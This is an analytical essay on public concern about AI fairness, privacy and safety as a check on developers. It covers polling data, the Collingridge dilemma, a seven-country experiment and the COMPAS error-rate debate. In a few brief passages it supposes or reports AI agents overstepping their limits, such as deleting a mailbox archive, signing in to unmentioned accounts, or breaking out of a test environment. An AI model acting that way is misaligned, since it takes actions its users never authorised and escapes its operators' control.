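# Public Concern about AI Fairness, Privacy and Safety as a Check on AI Development

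## What counts as a check on AI development

A societal check on artificial intelligence (AI) development is pressure from outside a developer's commercial plans that changes what AI the developer builds, when it builds it, or how people use it. Companies that develop AI make most of these decisions themselves, choosing the data, release dates and terms of use with revenue and rivals in mind. Voters, regulators, courts, journalists and academic researchers have tried to influence those decisions, and sometimes the companies' own employees have too, by campaigning against a product or a contract.

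Pressure counts as a check only if it leads a developer to make a change it would not have made anyway. A company that withdraws a feature because a regulator has threatened a fine is departing from its plan, whereas speeding up a slow chatbot to keep subscribers is part of the plan. This is hard to judge in practice because outsiders seldom learn what a company would otherwise have done.

Most of this pressure belongs to one of three agendas. The fairness agenda is research, campaigning and law aimed at AI decisions that treat groups of people unjustly. For example, a hiring tool that learns from a firm's past appointments may rank women below equally qualified men because the firm used to appoint mostly men. The privacy agenda concerns how AI systems collect, use and reveal personal data. In a typical case, someone writes about an illness on a public forum, a developer trains a chatbot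 on the forum, and the chatbot later repeats the details to a stranger.

The safety agenda aims to prevent severe accidents, dangerous misuse and loss of human control of AI. Much of its recent focus is on AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) defines these as AI that can plan towards goals and act on its environment "with little to no human oversight". For example, an agent asked to tidy a mailbox might also delete the archive, or sign in to an account that the user never mentioned. Similar errors would do more damage on a hospital's servers.

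Technical alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Researchers disagree about how much the term covers. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a usage in which a system is aligned if it reliably carries out users' tasks, while *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) sets out a range of targets from narrow instructions to contested human values. Alignment work differs from a societal check because it changes the system rather than the decisions of the company behind it. A hiring tool that follows instructions perfectly will still discriminate if an employer wants it to.

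Some technical researchers see a need for outside pressure on AI developers. Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers also face stronger incentives and accountability.

### From concern to conduct

Public concern affects a developer in five steps: people become concerned, the issue becomes salient to them, they organise to demand action, their demand leads to a binding rule or a cost for the developer, and the developer changes its conduct. The process can fail at any step.

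Public concern about a harm may never form. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that private firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source. These same features keep the public from noticing the harms. For example, an applicant rejected by the biased hiring tool gets the same email as every other rejected applicant.

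Salience is how much an issue affects the way people vote or act, as distinct from how much concern they report in polls. A woman can tell a pollster that she is very worried about AI and then vote based on rents and hospital waiting lists. This gap between concern and votes is easy to miss because polls still show high concern while politicians, who watch votes, do nothing.

Organised demand means that a group wants something specific and can keep asking for it. "Make AI safe" is too vague to write into a bill. The groups with the most to gain from a technology also tend to organise first. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on environmental and safety regulation, explains why: the benefits of an innovation are usually concrete, immediate and privately owned, while its harms are diffuse, delayed and shared. But according to the article, where people understand how a harm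 comes about, advocates of control often lose at first and then gain ground, because the activity grows and its effects become harder to dismiss.

A legislature, a regulator, a court, or perhaps a large customer must then turn the demand into a binding rule or a significant cost for developers. This can fail because no majority forms or, less obviously, because a rule is based on the wrong quantity. Some rules place extra requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues warn that such thresholds may become less effective, since developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers a question.

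Even a good rule may not change what a developer does. The developer can pay the fine, move the work abroad, or produce the required documents and change nothing else. It may also be unable to comply, because computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. A law requiring that agents never exceed their instructions, for example, would demand something nobody can currently guarantee. The societal check therefore depends on technical alignment at this last step, when a rule has to change conduct.

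Some checks skip steps between public concern and its effect on developers. One plaintiff with a good lawyer can impose a cost on a developer even if few voters care about the issue. Fear of future pressure can also act as a check. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, includes a comment that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident in the United States because of the public and regulatory backlash. If that is right, concern may restrain companies before any law exists. This is also the hardest kind of check to verify, because the evidence would be something a company did not do.

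### What a check can change

Some checks change how people use a finished product. For example, they may require an employer to have a person review a hiring tool's rankings, or require a chatbot to refuse questions about private individuals. Other checks change what a company trains, such as by keeping forum posts out of the training data.

Controls on use can be removed. This matters most for models whose weights, the numerical settings that determine a model's behaviour, are open for anyone to download. For these models, Casper and colleagues judge that careful filtering of the training data is at present the safeguard hardest to remove after release. Controls on products also don't cover the systems a company keeps for internal use, and leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. Rules on training are blunt, because the same model can screen job applications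 and summarise medical notes. *Social Control of Technological Risks* warns that where harm depends on use, a rule aimed at the technology itself may target the wrong thing, though it concedes that rules aimed at use are harder to monitor and more likely to conflict with people's liberties.

A check steers AI development if the work continues in a different direction or under different conditions, and stops it if a system, a training run or a line of research ends or pauses. Stopping can lead to steering. In the 1970s, biologists paused early recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger. The work then resumed under stricter laboratory rules. Public funders had strong influence over that research, but they have much less over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because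 those companies raise their own money.

### Four tests

A check on AI development is strong when outsiders can see the problem, act in time, and impose consequences that matter, and when those consequences apply to every competitor.

Developers have much more visibility into their models than outsiders do. They know what data went into a model, which faults appeared during development and how the model performed on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that much of this information never leaves the company. Some of the reasons for withholding it are legitimate, such as security and the protection of trade secrets, but secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed data. Independent researchers cannot rebuild a leading model to check it, because building one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Several jurisdictions have recently set up transparency and incident-reporting schemes,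 but it is too early to know how useful they are. How much outsiders can see also depends on the harm. An investigator can test a hiring tool by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, but no outsider can run a comparable experiment on an agent that works only inside the company that made it.

The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls this mismatch by its established name, the "pacing problem", and adds that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. Lawsuits and newspaper investigations can move faster than legislation, but they normally begin only after harm has occurred.

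Whether a setback matters to a developer depends on what it stands to gain. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A company with budgets of that size can treat a penalty of a few million dollars as an ordinary expense. A delayed release or an order to withdraw a product may hurt it more. Liability to victims could in principle be expensive too, but Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing law is adequate, because a victim must trace the harm to some design choice and responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the business that deployed it and the user.

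If one company bears a cost that its rivals do not, business may move to less careful firms, and total harm may not fall. Governments that regard AI as a strategic race are also tempted to avoid such costs. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* predicts that market forces will push firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable. Another proposes that developers jointly own an insurance company, which would police its members and set minimum standards. This would spread the cost among the developers who joined, without requiring a new law.

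A check can fail one of these tests and still be worth having. A newspaper investigation may expose a problem within weeks, but it usually names one company, so that company's rivals can carry on as before. A statute binds all the companies in a country, but it comes years later and doesn't cover companies abroad.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge argued that it is difficult to act in time to change a technology. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his formula: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. One of his examples was the car. Engineers could easily have altered its design in 1908, but no one could have predicted its effect on the air of large cities. When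 a scientist in Los Angeles traced smog to exhaust fumes in the 1950s, millions of people already depended on driving.

Collingridge's dilemma has two halves, one about knowledge and a less familiar one about power. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, revisit several of his reasons why a mature technology is hard to change. Competition narrows the options because rival firms all try to improve the same design and stop exploring others. Experts with ties to the technology deflect criticism of it. Scale adds to the problem, and he listed four signs of it, all of which a modern AI data centre has: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

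Waiting for better evidence can therefore be a mistake even for a cautious government. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes a flawed automated trading tool that many firms have adopted. A regulator who steps in early, with little information, might prevent the loss, but by the time full information is available it might be too late. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". They also note that a rule made too early can entrench a measure that does not work.

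Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse. He recommended keeping several technical options alive, moving in small steps, and choosing designs whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct. For AI, this would support a staged release to a limited group of users over publishing a model's weights, which no one can recall. Genus and Stirling object that, although Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, he never explained how to identify them or how they would prevail against more powerful interests.

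*Social Control of Technological Risks* makes the stronger objection, that the record of the past several decades refutes the dilemma in its extreme form because industrial countries brought many hazards under control. They did so most easily when the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. The dilemma should therefore affect the three agendas unequally. Discrimination in hiring is an old wrong, so regulators don't need years of data to know that it is harmful when software does it. Much the same is true of exposing private facts. An AI agent that escapes its operators' control is a newer kind of hazard, so early knowledge about it is poor.

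Nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest case of his dilemma, also turned out safer than he feared. The article attributes this to a small number of competently run plants and a general acceptance that strict control was necessary. Frontier AI developers are also few, but there is no comparable acceptance that AI needs strict control. The article places AI among its hardest cases, which are technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many different activities and a rule can easily cover too much or too little.

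### When each agenda reached a wide public

Specialists were working on AI fairness, privacy and safety before these subjects had a wide audience. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues cite studies of fairness and privacy in algorithms from 2012 onwards, and speculation about machines surpassing human intelligence from as early as 1993.

Newspaper readers began to hear about AI fairness in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. A study of errors in commercial face-analysis programs followed in 2018. Public attention to privacy peaked that same year, though AI was only part of the reason. Reporters revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users,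 and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect two months later. Chatbots revived public concern about AI in 2023.

Public concern about safety came after concern about fairness and privacy. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments met at Bletchley Park in England that November for the first AI Safety Summit, where they commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues covered bias and privacy in the first edition, published in January 2025. In the second, published in February 2026, they left both topics to other bodies and covered only risks that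 arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

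## What surveys show about public concern

The turning point in American opinion polls also came in 2023. Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026), a non-partisan research organisation, has asked American adults how they feel about the spread of AI in everyday life. They can answer that their concern outweighs their excitement, that their excitement outweighs their concern, or that they feel both equally. In 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. In the latest survey, of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, the share was 52%, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

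Almost all of that increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and the national figure has barely changed since. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives yearly figures by age group, which have changed much more.

| Year | More concerned, all adults | More excited, all adults | More concerned, aged 18–29 | More concerned, aged 50–64 |
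|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Adults under 30 were the least worried group in 2021 but are now more worried than people aged 50 to 64, whose concern has fallen 12 points from its peak. Pew does not explain that fall. Gallup (2026) also found that young adults' views of AI worsened more than other people's in 2026, after American attitudes had improved for two years.

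Unfamiliarity does not explain why younger adults worry about AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports another Pew survey, conducted in February 2026, of 5,119 adults. It found that 57% of those under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older people. About half of adults used chatbots of any kind, up from about a third in 2024. Yet in the summer 2026 survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the United States, compared with 29% of heavy users. People who already like AI probably use it more, so these figures are poor evidence that using AI reduces concern.

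Most Americans also think that AI is moving too fast. Gottfried and colleagues put the share at 63% in Pew's survey, with 19% saying the pace was about right, 2% saying it was too slow and 16% unsure. A poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, had nearly the same result. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Almost nobody was undecided in that poll, which may explain why its "about right" and "too slow" shares were larger than Pew's. In other American polls of 2026, the "too fast" share ranged from 59% in a January survey by Fox News to 71% in a May survey by YouGov (2026).

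More Americans are pessimistic than optimistic about AI's overall effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Its release, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, reports that 42% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next decade and 17% a positive one. Many of the rest expected good and bad effects equally.

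### Which worry leads

Fear of an AI catastrophe is now a majority view. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted on 16–18 September, found the same order. Most people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. Both dangers belong to the safety agenda, but a campaign that focuses only on AI escaping human control addresses the less common fear.

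Worry about privacy is as widespread and more one-sided. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expected it to make it more secure. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on thirteen areas of life over ten years. Personal privacy and data security scored worst, with 69% expecting a negative effect and 6% a positive one. Medical research was the only area in which optimists outnumbered pessimists.

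Worry about jobs has grown more clearly than other worries about AI in recent years. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. The fear is weaker when people are asked about their own household or job. A poll in Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), completed in June, found that 53% were worried that AI could cost them or someone in their household a job. In Annenberg's spring survey, only 29% were very or somewhat worried about losing their own job or working hours, although a further 30% were not working.

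Pollsters hardly ask about fairness. None of Annenberg's thirteen areas concerns discrimination, and the nearest evidence elsewhere is about decisions that software makes about individuals. Gallup asked whether AI performs various tasks better or worse than people, and found that the share who thought it was worse at making hiring recommendations was essentially unchanged. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reports that almost half of respondents to Pew's June survey did not want an AI model to decide whether an insurer accepts a claim. People might give such answers because they fear bias, but they might equally fear mistakes or want a human to argue with. These surveys don't show how many Americans worry about AI fairness, and it would be wrong to conclude that few do.

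Surveys that ask about one worry at a time find almost identical levels of concern, with 73% for human survival, 71% for data security and 71% for jobs. To rank the worries, a survey has to ask about them in the same form. Annenberg did this for three of them in June and July 2026, when 69% expected AI to harm privacy, 61% children's safety online and 58% employment. AP-NORC did it for two others and found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, describes a poll that made voters choose between economic disruption and loss of human control, and they leaned towards economic disruption as the greater concern. On this evidence, privacy is the most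 common worry about AI, and jobs outweigh loss of control when people have to pick. It would take an experiment, not a ranking, to show that one worry displaces another.

### Trust in government and companies

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, and most doubt that their government will regulate it well. In Annenberg's spring survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the same weeks, Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

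That rise was small because the parties moved in opposite directions. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. By 2026, under a Republican president, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. The most likely explanation is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it. If so, the question measures partisanship at least as much as any judgement about regulators.

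Confidence in companies is little higher. Gottfried and colleagues report that 59% of adults lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024, although a partisan gap has opened here too. In Quinnipiac's poll, trust in the leaders of AI companies was even lower, with 45% saying they had none at all and another 29% not much. When CBS News (2026) asked in a May 2026 poll what AI companies were trying to achieve, 78% said replacing human workers and 78% said more power for themselves, but 71% said scientific and medical advances.

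There is much less agreement on who should control the companies. Fox News found voters divided among the tech industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), with 11% choosing the president. Annenberg offered only two options, and 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and a third were not sure. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about four in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey trusted neither Democrats nor Republicans on AI. These answers give a legislator little idea of what to propose or who should enforce it.

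### How much the wording matters

In three polls from the first half of 2026, the share of Americans concerned about AI ranged from about half to four-fifths, depending on how the question was asked. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac survey from March in which 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Quinnipiac asked about each feeling separately, so people could report both. Pew asked respondents to weigh one feeling against the other, and 52% were more concerned than excited. YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adult citizens a list of words and let them tick as many as they liked; 47% ticked "concerned", and 54% ticked the milder "cautious".

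Some survey questions steer people towards an answer. The *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), from the campaign group Demand Progress, asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance" to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users, and 63% said yes. The examples are alarming, and the word "could" makes it hard to say no, because that means claiming that such a thing cannot happen. The same survey asked whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before release. If that question came straight afterwards, some people would have answered it with nuclear weapons in mind.

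A survey question can also pair a reasonable-sounding option with one that few people would recommend in any field. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% of respondents to an Axios Harris poll wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23% preferred to rush development and risk mistakes.

A lopsided survey question can still measure change if pollsters repeat it word for word. In Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026), respondents chose between a statement that AI has tremendous potential to improve life and one that it carries significant risks "such as job loss, loss of privacy, or data abuse". Only the second statement gives examples, so the level of support for each means little. Agreement with the statement about risks rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026, and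 this change means more because the imbalance was the same throughout.

Agreement bias also distorts survey results. Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them, particularly on subjects they have never thought about, so asking only whether they agree that AI needs rules will overstate support for rules. Pollsters can reduce the problem by making people choose between opposing positions. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) paired each policy with the strongest objection to it and tried several versions of some questions. Voters still preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. The institute campaigns for regulation, which is a reason for caution, but this design should have made its preferred answer less likely.

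Poll questions can also test support by mentioning a downside. When Quinnipiac asked whether companies that develop AI should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% said yes. But a delay to someone else's product doesn't obviously harm the respondent, and support might be lower if the question mentioned a more expensive subscription or a later medical treatment.

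Poll results also depend on the list of possible answers, and electricity can rank as the top concern only in polls that mention it. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one such poll, in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their greatest concern about AI, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses.

Even so, people do not answer these questions at random. Annenberg interviewed most of its spring respondents again in the summer. The correlation between their two answers about AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. Opinion was therefore moderately stable, and part of the shortfall from 1 will come from hurried answers rather than changes of mind.

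These questions also don't show how AI ranks against people's other concerns. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May 2026 Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, but voters can call any number of things urgent. Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears comes closer to a comparison. It covered 1,221 adults in April 2026, and the Greek news site Gazzetta published the ranking in *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. AI's harm to politics came third, with 52% afraid or very afraid of it, behind corrupt officials at 61% and a new world war at 58%, although a fear can rank that high and still have little salience.

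### Slower, but not stopped

According to CBS News, respondents to its September 2026 poll wanted to slow AI development, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Other polls from the same month seem to conflict with this. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, and 30% of adults chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports a Data for Progress survey in which more than two-thirds of voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI until guardrails exist and to ban "superintelligent" systems.

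The conflict is smaller than it looks. "Stop completely" sounds permanent, whereas the halt in Quinnipiac's poll would end after a safety evaluation, and the proposed pause would end when a new federal regulator had rules in place. The Data for Progress poll also asked voters about a single proposal, while Quinnipiac offered a milder option, which more respondents chose than the halt. Most Americans would probably accept a pause with a clear condition for ending it, but there is far less evidence that they would choose one unprompted.

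Rivalry with China complicates this further. Most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China does, according to CBS News, and Ortutay and Sanders note that President Donald Trump has opposed a slowdown because China would gain from it. But this argument seems to carry less weight with the public than others do. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults rated competing with China as a highly important aim for the government's AI policy, far fewer than the eight in ten who said so of human control. Competing with China mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

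A majority wants both to slow AI development and to stay ahead of China, but has not settled what should happen when these aims conflict. Politicians on either side can therefore cite a poll in their favour. In an Annenberg survey, 43% said that AI would have a negative impact on "U.S. competition with China", 5% said it would have a positive one and 30% were not sure. This result is hard to interpret because some of the 43% may have meant that America would fall behind, and others that the competition would become more dangerous.

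### An experiment in seven countries

A conjoint experiment asks people to choose between whole packages of policy, so they can't just say yes to both safety and innovation, as they can when a pollster asks about each separately. Researchers vary each feature of the packages at random and work out from thousands of choices how much each one affects people's decisions. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report such an experiment, run in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

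Each proposal for regulating AI had three features. It aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation, it was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and it applied either nationally or internationally. Each person made nine choices between two such proposals, three each about AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Someone who chose a national safety rule written by a government over an international innovation rule written by firms might have liked safety, governments or national rules, and that choice alone would not reveal which. But the features varied independently, so safety proposals were written by governments, and applied nationally, about as often as innovation proposals were. If people chose safety proposals more often over the whole experiment, safety must be the reason.

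Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, choosing safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. These figures somewhat understate the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose and respondents could not choose between safety and innovation. Where the purposes differed, the published figures imply that respondents chose safety roughly six times in ten. This preference is clear but much weaker than Quinnipiac's 86% would suggest, even allowing for the different countries and questions. When people had to give something up for safety, a substantial minority of their choices went to innovation.

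The other two preferences were only about a quarter as strong. Respondents leaned towards government over private authority and towards international over national rules, with differences between countries:

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
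| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No statistically significant preference | Government | National |

Citizens of the two leading AI powers, unlike those of the other countries surveyed, do not favour international rules, which makes it less likely that public opinion will push either country into a treaty. Preferences also depended on what the rules covered. People had no clear preference between governments and firms as rule-makers for the workplace, but they favoured governments for policing and warfare. Support for international rules was strongest for military AI.

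Left-right ideology made no difference to these choices, but people who saw AI as dangerous, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally gave more weight to safety. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs gave safety less weight than others did and were more in favor of government authority. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and the market, is the furthest from what citizens want, including Americans.

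The experiment has some weaknesses. "People's safety against AI harms" sounds more appealing than "technological innovation in AI", although Lundgren and Tallberg tried to correct for this by describing benefits and risks at equal length beforehand. Every option was a form of regulation, so respondents could not choose to leave AI unregulated. "Safety" also has a broader meaning here than in the safety agenda, because the harms discussed in the three fields include job losses, surveillance and bias as well as loss of human control. The result is therefore evidence of support for protection from AI in general, but it gives little indication of how much people value protection from the most extreme risks.

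### Where optimism prevails

People in some countries are less concerned about AI than Americans are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than thirty countries, describes people in Southeast Asia as consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it. North Americans and Europeans expect less from AI and are more sceptical of it.

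People who are optimistic about AI may still want it regulated. Chinese respondents in the seven-country study had the weakest preference for safety over innovation, yet they were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI, along with the British and the Americans. Indians also put relatively little weight on safety, and their support for regulation was among the lowest, though still well above neutral. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India give more weight to economic growth, while people in countries on the edge of the AI economy, such as Brazil and South Africa, may be more willing to let firms take charge because they doubt their state's capacity. These explanations are plausible, but they rest on only seven countries. The study also recruited respondents from online panels, whose members in poorer countries are probably richer and more urban than average.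 Quotas for age, gender and education can only partly correct for this.

### Why the incidents of 2026 changed so little

*Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (Ipsos, 2025) reports that in an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 67% of Americans expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. The share had hardly changed by October 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, public warnings about rogue systems, and calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was similarly steady, at 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September.

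This is surprising, because events have changed public opinion about other dangerous technologies. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear power, where accidents have sharply shifted public views on regulation.

One likely reason is that most people inclined to fear a loss of control already did. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (May 2023) was published long before any of these incidents. In 2026, a Minnesota truck driver explained his unease to the Associated Press by referring to the film *Terminator*. News of a misbehaving agent confirms what someone with that expectation already thought, so it does not change his survey answer.

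The question may also miss a real change in concern, because it only counts the people who expect a loss of control. Someone whose vague unease has turned into alarm is counted the same way before and after. Pollsters could detect such a shift by asking how worried people are, but only if they had asked the same question before the summer.

People's concern probably also depends on how close AI seems to their own lives. In a January 2026 poll reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026), 53% of voters said that AI had not made much difference to their lives. An agent that breaks out of a company's test environment does not affect their daily lives either. Data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI, are easier to notice, and opinion about them has moved quickly. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose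 from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys. Most respondents took part in both, so a change in who answered cannot account for the rise. Their expectations of AI's impact on the country did not change over the same four months.

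## How concern about fairness became audits and laws

Pollsters rarely ask about AI fairness, so fairness campaigners have relied on measurements rather than public opinion. When they succeeded, someone documented a harm, researchers agreed on how to measure it, auditors named a product, and then a company or legislature responded. Their best-known case stalled because experts could not agree on how to measure the harm.

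### COMPAS and its error rates

The company Northpointe developed COMPAS, the courtroom software that ProPublica investigated in 2016. It gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Journalists obtained the scores of 18,610 people there through a public records request. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they then matched the scores to court and jail records and checked which defendants the police had arrested for a new offence within two years.

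The main comparison covered 7,214 defendants and counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The false-positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who received such a score, was 45% for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). White defendants benefited more often from the opposite error. Among defendants who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants.

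Northpointe replied that a given prediction was about equally reliable for both races, a property statisticians call predictive parity. ProPublica's own figures support this: among defendants who scored 5 or more, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, defended COMPAS using a closely related test, calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their race.

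Two other criticisms of the investigation mattered less. Some critics thought 5 was too low a threshold, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that the error rates remained far apart at a much higher one. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a data-processing mistake had raised the calculated overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. The mistake barely affected the false-positive rates, because these depend only on people who did not reoffend. A deeper problem is that both sides used arrests to measure crime. If the police are more likely to arrest black people for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how often black defendants commit crimes.

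### Why one score cannot pass both tests

Chouldechova showed that the two sides were asking for things that no realistic score could deliver together. Her proof uses an identity that links four quantities within any group:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

FPR is the false-positive rate, and p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who are not flagged. Any three of these values determine the fourth.

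Suppose a court scores 1,000 people in each of two groups. In the first group 500 people reoffend (a base rate of 0.5), and in the second 400 do (a base rate of 0.4). In both groups, 60% of the people the score flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and the score misses 35% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.35). In the first group, the score flags 325 of the 500 people who reoffend. For them to make up 60% of everyone flagged, it must also flag about 217 of the 500 who do not, a false-positive rate of about 43%. In the second group, it flags 260 of the 400 who reoffend and about 173 of the 600 who do not, a false-positive rate of about 29%.

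Nobody in this example treated the groups differently. The gap comes entirely from the base rates, which in the Broward data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A more accurate score would shrink the gap but not eliminate it. With a PPV of 0.9 and the same FNR, the false positive rates fall to about 7% and 5%, but the first is still one and a half times the second.

The court could insist on equal false-positive rates instead. If the score still catches 65% of reoffenders in each group but has a false-positive rate of 29% in both, its PPV must be about 69% in the first group and still 60% in the second. A judge would then have to know a defendant's group to interpret a "high risk" label, because flagged people in the second group would be less likely to reoffend than those in the first.

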